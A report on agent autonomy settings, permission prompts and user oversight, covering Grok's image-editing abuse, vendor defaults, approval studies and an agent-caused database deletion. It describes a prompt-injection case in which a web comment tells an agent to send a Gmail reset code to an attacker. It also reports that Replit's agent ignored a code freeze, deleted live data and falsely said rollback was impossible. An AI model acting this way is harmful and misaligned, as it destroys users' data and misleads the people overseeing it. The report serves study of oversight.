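xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and the sexualisation of children. The rule on adults did not mention consent, and a user could argue that a picture of a woman in a transparent bikini was not pornographic. That helps to explain why *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* found a gap in xAI's terms for intimate images of adults.

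In late December 2025, X, the social network under the same ownership as xAI, introduced a button for editing posted images with Grok. Users could also reply to a photograph and ask Grok's account to change it. The person pictured did not have to agree. Grok published the result in the replies, where other users could see it and copy the request. Many people asked Grok to put women in bikinis or underwear, and some did the same with pictures of children.

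The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January, or roughly 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based the estimate on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok's account had posted on X. The estimate is a poor guide to the number of victims, because it does not separate altered photographs of real people from images that Grok invented from a written description. It also counts pictures of people in swimwear. But even if only a small fraction showed real people who had not consented, there would have been thousands of victims.

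Elon Musk, who controls both companies, responded on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. This put the responsibility on users, as the terms of service do.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one into xAI two days later. On 26 January the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features.

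On 9 January the companies limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. Payment details make abusers easier to identify, but for a few days the change also made a forbidden use available only to subscribers. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the new restrictions still obtained sexualised images of real people in some cases.

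xAI cannot rely on the defence that protects the makers of word processors. A request to put the woman in a photograph into a bikini states what the user wants, and the software has the photograph in front of it. Apps for making fake nude pictures had existed for years, so the abuse was predictable, and X had placed the editing button beside pictures of people who had never asked for it. The January block was imperfect, but X announced it within about three weeks of introducing the button. A similar block at launch would have cost honest users very little, mostly the chance to see themselves in different swimwear.

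## Autonomy settings that remove the checks the terms require

X launched its image-editing button without a check and had to add one within three weeks. Companies that make agents usually include a check from the start, the permission prompt, but they also offer settings that remove it. The prompt is the obvious moment for users to do the review that the terms require. If users turn it off, they still have to review the agent's actions, but the agent no longer waits for them to do so.

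### How an agent gets its authority

An agent's authority depends first on what the sandbox lets it reach on a computer. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a standard setup for Codex in which commands have no network access and the agent can change files only in the working folder and temporary folders. Even within those folders, the sandbox protects the history that Git, the version-control program, keeps of the files, so an agent that ruins a project can't also erase what the user would need to restore it.

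What an agent can do in online services depends on which accounts the user has connected and how freely it may use them. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission levels. ChatGPT can ask before reading or changing anything, read freely but ask before making changes, carry out low-risk actions without asking, or carry out all supported actions. The standard account-wide menu omits the last level, though users may be able to choose it for a single app.

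Other settings determine which actions trigger a prompt. Codex normally asks when it needs to leave the working folder or use the network. In connected apps, it always asks before an action that the tool's developer has labeled as destructive. If the developer of a photo-storage connector forgot to label its delete function, this rule would not apply.

Approval prompts also become rarer as users save their answers. A shop owner might ask ChatGPT to add a delivery to her calendar and, if ChatGPT offers the option, click "Always allow". ChatGPT can then take other supported actions through that account without asking, although some still require a safety review. A second calendar account would have its own setting. xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, the guide to an agent that can work in the background, describes a similar button that can save a rule for matching actions.

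Each saved permission may be sensible by itself, but the user has to remember to review them as they build up. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* tells users where to find the websites and desktop programs they have allowed and remove access they no longer need. Changing a permission in ChatGPT does not disconnect the account, which the user has to do separately.

Full access in Codex removes the sandbox and the approval prompts. It also removes the protection on Git history, which the sandbox provided, and switches web search from a stored index to live pages. Live pages increase the risk of prompt injection, in which someone plants text on a page and the agent follows it as an instruction. A user who only wanted fewer interruptions may not expect the other changes.

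OpenAI does require users of the ChatGPT desktop app to enable full access in the settings before they can select it, according to *权限* ("Permissions"), the Chinese edition of its guide to permission modes. The app also warns that full access "significantly increases the risk of data loss, leaks, or unexpected behavior".

In an office, the person who loosens an agent's settings may not be the person who uses it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* explains how staff can build agents and share them with colleagues. A workspace agent asks before changing anything in a connected app unless its builder selects "Never ask", an option some apps permit. The builder can also let colleagues use the agent through a shared connection. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that agents in the messaging service Slack generally need such connections, because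 Slack can't pause a task while each person signs in.

Suppose an office manager connects her own email account to an agent and turns off approval for sending messages. A colleague asks the agent in Slack to answer a complaint, and it promises the customer a refund in the manager's name. OpenAI warns about this risk and recommends a service account, which belongs to the organisation rather than a person. The employer would probably still be responsible under its contract with OpenAI. But the manager never saw the request, and the colleague may not have known the message would go out without approval.

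### The defaults in late 2026

The table compares six products. The entries for Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot come from the documentation that Farrag and Saber archived on 16 August. The entry for dots, OpenAI's always-on personal agents, comes from *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026).

| Product | Default | What users can change | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
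| Claude Code | Auto mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor on Pro, Max and Team plans; auto mode is off on Enterprise plans | Some modes remove the prompt before commands that alter the system | Farrag and Saber, August 2026 |
| Codex | Works without asking in the project folder; asks to leave it or use the network | Turn off the prompts, the sandbox or both | OpenAI, undated manual |
| Cursor | No stated default for letting an agent approve code; Farrag and Saber infer that it is off | Set the highest risk level that the agent may approve | Farrag and Saber, August 2026 |
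| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Cannot approve or merge its own changes; automated workflows wait for a person | Let the workflows run without approval | Farrag and Saber, August 2026 |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | Ask before making changes in connected apps; the whole feature was off at launch for Enterprise customers | Select "Never ask" for some apps | OpenAI, April 2026; OpenAI, undated help page |
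| Dots | An automated check reviews actions that could affect accounts or share information; read-only when working without a task | Let the agent work directly on a laptop | Riley, September 2026 |

The Claude Code default conflicts most clearly with the terms, because Anthropic still requires consumers to confirm Claude's actions for themselves. If a Pro customer's sessions start in auto mode by default, Anthropic can hardly argue that the customer chose to go without that check. The customer can still read the finished code before using it, but by then the agent may already have deleted something they needed.

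Business customers sometimes get stricter settings than private ones. Claude Code's auto mode is off by default on Enterprise plans, and ChatGPT does not offer "Always allow" as a lasting permission to members of managed workspaces. This is reasonable, since an employee can damage a whole company's data. However, a private customer is less likely to have an IT department that keeps backups.

### How many checks the software enforces

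Farrag and Saber compared software controls and terms using 121 archived items, or 107 distinct documents after removing duplicates. The four tools were GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin, Cognition's coding agent. The study did not include OpenAI's Codex.

They divided the work into nine events: assigning a task, approving the agent's plan, writing the change, opening a pull request (a proposal to add the change to a project's shared code), running automated checks, reviewing the change, approving it, merging it into the shared code, and deploying it for people to use. For each event, they recorded who may act, who acted, who must check, and what record remains. They recorded who bears the consequences by provider instead, because no contract divided that responsibility by event.

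A search of the eighteen policy documents found no words for five of the nine events in this process. Words for the other four appeared only in unrelated senses, such as the "assignment" of a contract to another company. The terms require developers to check the output but don't specify whether they must do so before approving a change, merging it or deploying it.

Farrag and Saber classified the checks by whether the software stops the work until the check has happened and whether a person performs it. They had started with a single scale, on which a check was enforced by the software, recommended in the documentation, or mentioned in neither. A Cursor product that enforces a check but has an agent perform it did not fit that scale.

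The two questions give four combinations:

- GitHub holds back automated workflows on Copilot's pull requests until a person approves them.
- Cursor can hold back a change until its own agent approves it.
- Anthropic advises people to review changes before merging them, but that advice does not block anything.
- Bugbot, Cursor's review program, comments on every pull request without stopping it.

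Even when a person must approve the work, their approval is weak evidence that they reviewed it. Farrag and Saber point out that someone who clicks GitHub's approval button without reading the code meets the same requirement as someone who reads every line.

Farrag and Saber's main comparison covers eighteen mechanisms, fifteen of which pause the work. Vendors clearly state the default for six. Farrag and Saber inferred the other nine defaults, usually from an instruction to turn the mechanism on. Users can turn thirteen of the fifteen on or off, or may be able to bypass them. The two exceptions are the prompt that Devin shows before it deploys a program through its hosting feature and GitHub's rule that Copilot cannot approve or merge its own pull request.

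A team that installs one of these tools may therefore not be able to tell from the documentation which checks are active. This is a serious fault, because the team has agreed to be responsible for checking.

The classification seems fairly reliable. A second person, who had not seen the first set of answers, agreed on 23 of 25 decisions. But four of the fifteen mechanisms work only in a particular mode, and excluding them would leave eleven. Farrag and Saber also count Claude Code's block on merging unapproved changes as a check by a person, because a person must retry the blocked action. That seems generous, since an AI model decides what to block.

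The claims about missing documentation were less reliable. Later readers refuted five of the original eight by finding relevant passages. No second person checked the defaults either, so some of the nine inferred ones may be wrong.

### Cursor approves code that the user must evaluate

Anysphere's PR Routing & Approval product can do the evaluation that its terms assign to the user. A customer sets the highest risk level the agent may approve. The agent then rates each pull request and approves those that meet the customer's criteria, unless another AI reviewer has found a problem that needs a person's attention. Anysphere states that the product does not replace a full code review.

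Programmers have used automatic approval for years. A simple program might merge every minor update to a software library once the tests pass, following a preset rule without judging what is in the update. Cursor's agent assesses the change itself, which is closer to what a human reviewer does. An agent with approval rights can also dismiss a person's review.

The product does not necessarily contradict the terms, because a customer can delegate an evaluation and still be responsible for it, as Farrag and Saber acknowledge. But in that case Anysphere sells an evaluation while the customer bears the risk that it is wrong.

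The arrangement also makes it hard to establish later what happened. Suppose Cursor's agent approves a change to the way an online shop calculates sales tax, and seven months later an accountant finds that the shop has been charging too little. If the owner wants to know whether anybody considered the tax rules, the audit log won't help, because GitHub keeps its records of reviews for only 180 days. Even a recent record would not show what the approver assessed, or whether the review approved the change or only left comments. The log has a field that marks agents, but Farrag and Saber found no page stating whether it would mark an approval made through the service account that a team's Cursor automations share.

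GitHub has since moved in the same direction, announcing on 1 September 2026 that administrators could let Copilot's code review approve changes. The option was off by default.

### GitHub's terms describe output

GitHub's case is different because its terms barely cover the agent. According to its documentation, Copilot writes changes under its own name and opens pull requests. But the AI section of the terms for individual users, effective April 2026, covers "input" and "output" and never mentions an agent or autonomous action. The closest provision elsewhere in those terms makes the owner of a machine account, which a person sets up for automated use, responsible for what the account does.

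The terms for enterprise customers use the word "agent", but for agents that customers create themselves. These customers may also have a less explicit duty to check Copilot's output than individual users, who must review, test and validate it before using it. Farrag and Saber found no express duty of that kind for large customers in three documents that GitHub publishes, though they did not examine the Microsoft product terms to which those documents refer.

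Large customers may still have to do the check, because other law or their own code review rules may require it. But the contract would be more useful if it described the product the customer actually has.

GitHub's software is stricter than its terms. If a project requires approval for changes, the person who asks Copilot for a change cannot supply it, so someone else must. But Farrag and Saber infer that this requirement is off by default. GitHub also offers an "agent merge" feature, in which a user asks Copilot to fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it as soon as the project's rules allow, which could be almost immediately on a project with few rules.

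Farrag and Saber do not claim that these gaps have harmed anyone. They studied documents, and did not look for accidents or legal disputes.

### Agents that work while the user is away

A coding agent usually starts when a user gives it a task, and the user can watch it work. OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026, designed to work for much longer without direction. Riley reports that each dot has its own cloud computer and can use more than 4,000 apps. Its owner can give it a goal and then do something else. Keverenge (2026) writes in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that dots can also watch ongoing work and suggest or complete the next steps.

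OpenAI's terms require oversight suited to the task and its consequences, which owners can't easily provide while they are flying or asleep. Owners can open the dot's computer at any time to see what it is doing, but the product's appeal is that they don't need to. OpenAI also tells them to review consequential work because dots "can still make mistakes", but a review the next morning is too late if the dot has already sent a report to a client.

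Some of OpenAI's design choices reduce the problem. A dot without a task looks for ways to help, but it can only read from connected apps during that time, so it cannot send a message or change a record. When it has a task, it must pass an automated check before any action that could affect the owner's accounts or share information. A separate monitoring system can pause or stop it. Keverenge adds that dots ask for approval before sensitive actions.

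One early tester had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot detected the omission, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. Most people would probably want an assistant to behave this way, and it also satisfies the terms, because a person reviewed the action before it had any effect outside his own files.

An agent that asks for approval needs a rule for when the owner does not answer. xAI's background agent runs most actions without asking and shows an approval card for the rest. If the task started without the user, the request expires after about ten minutes. This is safer than treating silence as consent, but a user who keeps missing requests during meetings has a good reason to click "Always allow" next time. Users of ChatGPT's workspace agents have the same reason to do so for scheduled tasks, since they are unlikely to answer a prompt at three in the morning.

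Other software can also start a workspace agent through OpenAI's API. The API accepts the request but does not return a task identifier or let the program retrieve the agent's answer, so the program cannot check that answer before carrying on. For Enterprise customers, OpenAI keeps a record of each run that administrators can examine afterwards.

### Signed-in browsers and broad requests

An agent that uses websites may need to sign in to them, and it can stay signed in after the task ends. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes an earlier product that paused when a site required a password, so that the user could take over its browser and type the password in. OpenAI took no screenshots during that time, but the browser kept its cookies, the small files that keep a person signed in, until the user cleared them or signed out. Someone who signed in to a shop to return shoes could therefore still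 be signed in when they gave the agent a different task the following week.

OpenAI gives an example of how an attacker could exploit such access. A user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner, using their calendar and recent emails. The agent reads a malicious comment on a website, with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to the attacker. To stop this, the user would have to notice the agent opening an email unrelated to the dinner.

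That product is no longer available, and OpenAI directs users to ChatGPT Work and its cloud browser for similar tasks. OpenAI's help pages conflict on whether this browser can sign in to websites. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* states that it does not sign in or complete payments, and that a task stops if it needs either. But the help centre's index, *ChatGPT*, says the browser handles tasks "including on websites where you sign in". One of these descriptions is presumably out of date, and a customer needs to know which before using the browser with a bank account.

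OpenAI's advice for ChatGPT agent also fits badly with how it introduced the product. It told users to avoid broad requests such as "Check my email and handle everything", and to monitor the agent while it worked. But when it launched the agent in 2025, OpenAI promised, "You're always in control", according to *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers*, News Sniffer's copy of a press report. The company had trained the model to ask before taking destructive or irreversible actions. That gives users some control, but if they were always in control, they should not also need a warning about vague requests.

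Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* notes that OpenAI's launch examples included asking the agent to look at the user's calendar and email. Reading an inbox is much less risky than handling everything in it, but the examples still taught people to give the agent the kind of access that made a vague request dangerous.

OpenAI has promoted its newer agents for broader work. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements and debugging computer systems among the tasks that OpenAI says dots can do. On its sales page for businesses, OpenAI says that workspace agents "can run real workflows on their own" and that they act "with the right approvals". Both can be true if the agent stops for approval at a few important points, but not if the builder selects "Never ask" to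 make the workflow run on its own.

### Why skilled users want full access

Full access can still be a reasonable choice. Many programmers run agents in a container, an isolated environment that they can delete and rebuild if the agent damages it. A prompt before each command would add little protection for files they are willing to lose. OpenAI recommends full access inside a container when Codex's own sandbox cannot run there, because the container then limits what the agent can reach.

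OpenAI warns that even in a container, a malicious project could steal anything inside it, including the user's Codex credentials, and tells programmers to use this setup only with projects they trust. Backups would not help against theft, because they only restore lost files.

Long tasks are another reason for these settings. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes infrastructure that keeps agents running "reliably for days". An agent that requests network access just after its user goes to bed could wait all night for an answer. Programmers also run agents inside automated test systems, where no one is present to approve requests.

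According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Codex users until recently had to choose between frequent requests for approval and full access. Automated review now lets them reduce interruptions without giving up the sandbox. OpenAI reports that sessions using it stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than those with manual approval.

Full access in a well-built container can also satisfy OpenAI's terms, because oversight suited to the task may mean preparing the environment carefully and inspecting the result. On an ordinary home computer, the same setting lets the agent edit any file, many of which may have no backup.

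## Whether users supply the oversight expected of them

The providers assume in their terms that users know what they have agreed to, choose settings that suit the task and check what the agent does. Researchers measured how people respond to contracts, default settings and repeated warnings long before agents existed. Several studies from 2026 look at what people do when an agent asks for permission.

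### Few people open the contract

Some economists have argued that even if most customers ignore the terms, a minority who read them and shop elsewhere when they are bad would give sellers a reason to keep them fair for everybody. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tested this idea by tracking 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, a very small minority to rely on, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

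Bakos and colleagues concluded that the obstacle was reading and understanding the licence, since opening it took almost no effort. If so, a more prominent link would not help much.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 participants to join NameDrop, a social network they had invented. Reading its terms of service at a normal speed would have taken 15 to 17 minutes. Participants spent 51 seconds on average, and 93% agreed to the terms. The terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment and allowed the company to share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency, but 98% of participants missed these clauses.

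According to PCWorld, the participants were undergraduates from one large communication class. A student joining a free social network has less reason to read the terms than a company buying a coding agent for its staff, but a consumer who installs a desktop agent is probably more like the student. A contract can bind her even if she hasn't read it, but she can hardly follow any advice in it to make a backup.

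### Why people keep default settings, and when they don't

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 58 experiments on defaults, with 73,675 participants in total. Defaults had a large average effect, between 0.63 and 0.68 standard deviations. In a choice between two options, this means people choose the preselected one about 27 percent more often, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*.

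Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep default settings. Changing a setting takes effort, even if only a minute in a menu. People also tend to read a default as a recommendation, assuming the company knows its product and chose sensibly. And they judge the alternatives against the default, so they notice what they would lose by switching more than what they would gain. A user whose agent already works without asking may see approval prompts as a loss of speed, while one who started with prompts may see turning them off as a loss of protection.

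However, the size of the effect varies widely. White et al. (2021) point out in *The Limits of Defaults* that many of the combined studies found no effect or a negative one, and their own work suggests that defaults matter most when people decide quickly.

Permission prompts are an unusual default because keeping them takes more effort than removing them. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default, and many users found ways to avoid the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

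Automatic review is now the default on most plans, so effort, implied endorsement and the reference point all favour leaving it on. Users are therefore probably much more likely to abandon a default that requires supervision than one that doesn't, and providers can't assume that users will keep the prompts just because the product came with them.

### Repeated warnings lose their effect

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequences. People stop reading a dialog box that has been harmless the last forty times, just as they stop hearing a ticking clock. The next prompt may be as informative as the first, but the user has learned that reading it rarely changes their answer.

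Anthropic measured the decline in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not why. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Automatic review blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

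Habituation during the session explains only part of this poor result, because more than four in five testers missed the danger even near the beginning. Perhaps they were already used to such prompts from their own work, or did not care what happened to somebody else's test environment. Anthropic also does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it did not, the testers who had got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

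Anthropic published the experiment to support its decision to make automatic review the default, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. Its earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more cautious. It reported that the automatic reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted, and it called the feature "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. The later experiment compares the software with typical testers, so it doesn't show how a careful reviewer would do.

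### What everyday users let an agent do

Most research on permission prompts concerns programmers. Yan (2026) studied people from outside the software industry, who are more like the owner of the photo folder. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan recruited US residents online in August 2026 and kept 113 of 121 submissions under exclusion rules set in advance.

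Each participant supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and trip planning. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

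Yan compared three ways of handling permission. One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Before the day began, the third group set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act.

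People who set standing rules stopped the least overreach, even though they had made those decisions calmly and in advance.

| Permission design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 seconds |
| Automatic review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 seconds |
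| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with automatic review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time, because participants also had to set the rules.

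The rules failed mostly because participants chose "ask first" for 114 of the 140, which left them to make those decisions later in the day. They then approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unrequested actions and nothing useful, but 23 of the 35 participants chose to be asked. All three groups still reported feeling in control.

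Yan can't say why people with standing rules approved more. These people saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about, so the comparison leaves out the firmest refusals. Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

Approving overreach is not always a mistake either. All 31 people in the rules group who saw the request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and many travellers would be glad of such a call. Someone who accepts $12 travel insurance may simply want it. Approving the deletion is harder to explain as a reasonable choice, because nobody had asked for it and the prompt described it as permanent. Yet between 35% and 59% of the people who saw it, depending on the group, allowed it. They may have been more careless than usual because the timesheet was fictional.

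### What programmers approve

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Although programmers should be better placed to judge an agent's requests, 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type without close review.

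Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference too small to be reliable. Reviewing the code can't replace reviewing the actions, because a command can delete a database without leaving any trace in the code.

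Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users might both hear more of these stories and approve more actions without close review, but the association remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The stories probably did not make people careless, but the result gives little reason to hope that publicity about accidents will make users review more closely.

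*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a somewhat more reassuring picture, based on 18 interviews and a survey in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. If that is accurate, many programmers sensibly give more attention to riskier requests. One interviewee said that reading everything "defeats the point of being faster".

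These are people's own accounts, however, and a laboratory experiment gives a reason to distrust them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not catch. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

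In that experiment, experience with agents made no measurable difference to how many of the hidden faults people caught. Skill in Python did make a difference. Beginners caught 16.7% of the faults and advanced programmers caught 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. A provider therefore can't safely assume that someone who has used its product for a long time supervises it well.

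### Prompts that do not show enough

Some bad approvals have little to do with inattention. For example, a user might allow an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent then copies the full invoice records into a file and asks for permission to send it. Because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, a user who reads every word of the prompt may still approve it.

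In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged six safe and six unsafe requests from an AI agent. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the safe ones. Another group also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps. That group approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests and 87.5% of the safe ones, but the typical decision took 39 seconds instead of 16. Missing information therefore accounted for much of the failure with the conventional prompt. At 39 seconds each, a hundred requests a day would take a user more than an hour.

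*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without approval prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

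### Whether a high approval rate is a bad sign

The most often quoted figures are the approval rates for Claude Code. Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it gave the figure as 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click reflexively, but concedes that most prompts probably concern safe commands.

If one in 200 proposed actions were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99.5%, which is a higher share than Claude Code's users approve. So the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether users are paying attention.

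To support its interpretation, Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that the same product can get people to push back. But users may reject a plan because they would like a different approach, while they are unlikely to have a view on whether the agent should list the files in a folder.

Experienced users also let agents act without approval more often. In data that Anthropic released in February 2026 and The Decoder reported, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% to about 9% of the agent's turns. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something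 goes wrong.

That may well be good supervision. Part of the change may also come from users simply setting up the product as they like it, as Anthropic noted in the same study, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces. People who reach 750 sessions are presumably those for whom the agent has worked well, so the curve does not show how a typical beginner would change.

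Users can also oversee an agent in ways other than answering approval prompts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they also set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. Someone who approves every prompt may still be supervising in another way, such as by running the agent in a container.

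Two results from Wu and colleagues are evidence against assuming that this usually happens. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Developers also intervened mainly to keep the work on course. While 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers can interrupt an agent in time to correct a bad design, but not to stop a deletion that takes less than a second.

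The same uncertainty affects the best long-term evidence. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over about seven months as they completed 11,429 reviews of code changes submitted by agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by humans fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

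Yu and colleagues think habituation fits best, because a reviewer with justified trust would approve more but keep inspecting as thoroughly. But reviewers mostly comment on problems, so better code would also produce fewer comments, even if reviewers inspected it just as thoroughly. The reviewers may also have learned to give the agents clearer tasks. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality over time. Without one, nobody can tell whether the extra approvals were mistakes.

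### Telling inattention from justified trust

If three of 100 requests are dangerous, a user who refuses exactly those three has the same 97% approval rate as one who clicks "approve" almost automatically and refuses three harmless requests by accident. A useful study therefore has to record separately what people do with safe and dangerous requests.

A few studies measure responses to both safe and unsafe actions, and they suggest that people can tell the two apart to some extent, but not reliably. In Yan's experiment, participants who decided on every action allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones and about 40% of those that overreached. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers with a conventional prompt also approved far more safe requests than unsafe ones. Anthropic's testers failed to block most dangerous commands, but Anthropic did not report how often they blocked harmless ones, so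 its experiment does not show whether they could tell the difference.

Records of what happened after an approval would also help. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. The comparison is weak evidence about ordinary sessions, because it covers only flagged ones and people may choose manual approval for riskier work. A better study would follow the same users from their first session and record the lost files and reversed changes that followed their approvals. If experienced users approved more but suffered no more harm on equally risky tasks, their trust would look justified.

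The most direct test would be to occasionally insert a dangerous request, at random, among the real ones that users see in their own projects. Users who approve requests because they have good reason to trust them should reject the dangerous one, whereas inattentive users would approve it like the rest. A provider could do this safely with consenting customers, since it would only have to change the text of the prompt, as Anthropic did with its testers.

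## Cases of deleted files and databases

Experiments with permission prompts measure how often people approve a dangerous request, but the participants don't lose anything. In five incidents between July 2025 and November 2026, agents reportedly deleted files or databases that people needed. A company confirmed the main facts of two incidents. Accounts of the other three come almost entirely from the users' online posts.

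### Replit's shared database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days "vibe coding" an app with Replit's agent, which means he described what the program should do and let the AI write it. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

It could do so because Replit gave an app one database for both testing and live data. Lemkin had not chosen this arrangement and, according to SaaStr, did not know about it, though other customers did. In *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a forum thread from when Replit still worked this way, a new user asked how to update an app without overwriting its live data. Someone replied that Replit didn't directly allow separate databases.

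Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the program, and according to SaaStr he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and no mode that let Lemkin discuss plans with the agent without also letting it make changes. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands anyway.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data himself. SaaStr calls the agent's false answer deception. It also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so a lack of information may explain the false answer just as well. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the answer.

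Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". He offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). The Stack quotes him as saying that Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. The numbers of records and warnings come from Lemkin, and Masad did not confirm them.

Replit started separating test and production databases that weekend, and Masad promised a planning-only mode. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and, for most apps, can only read a copy of it. That restriction would have prevented Lemkin's loss.

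The agent can still edit the development database, so a customer who keeps real records there faces the same risk Lemkin did. Customers can also lose data when they publish an update that renames a column, because Replit deletes the column's data unless they confirm the rename. Under the old system, a copied app shared a database with the original, and Replit shut down the last of these shared databases only in June 2026.

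### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

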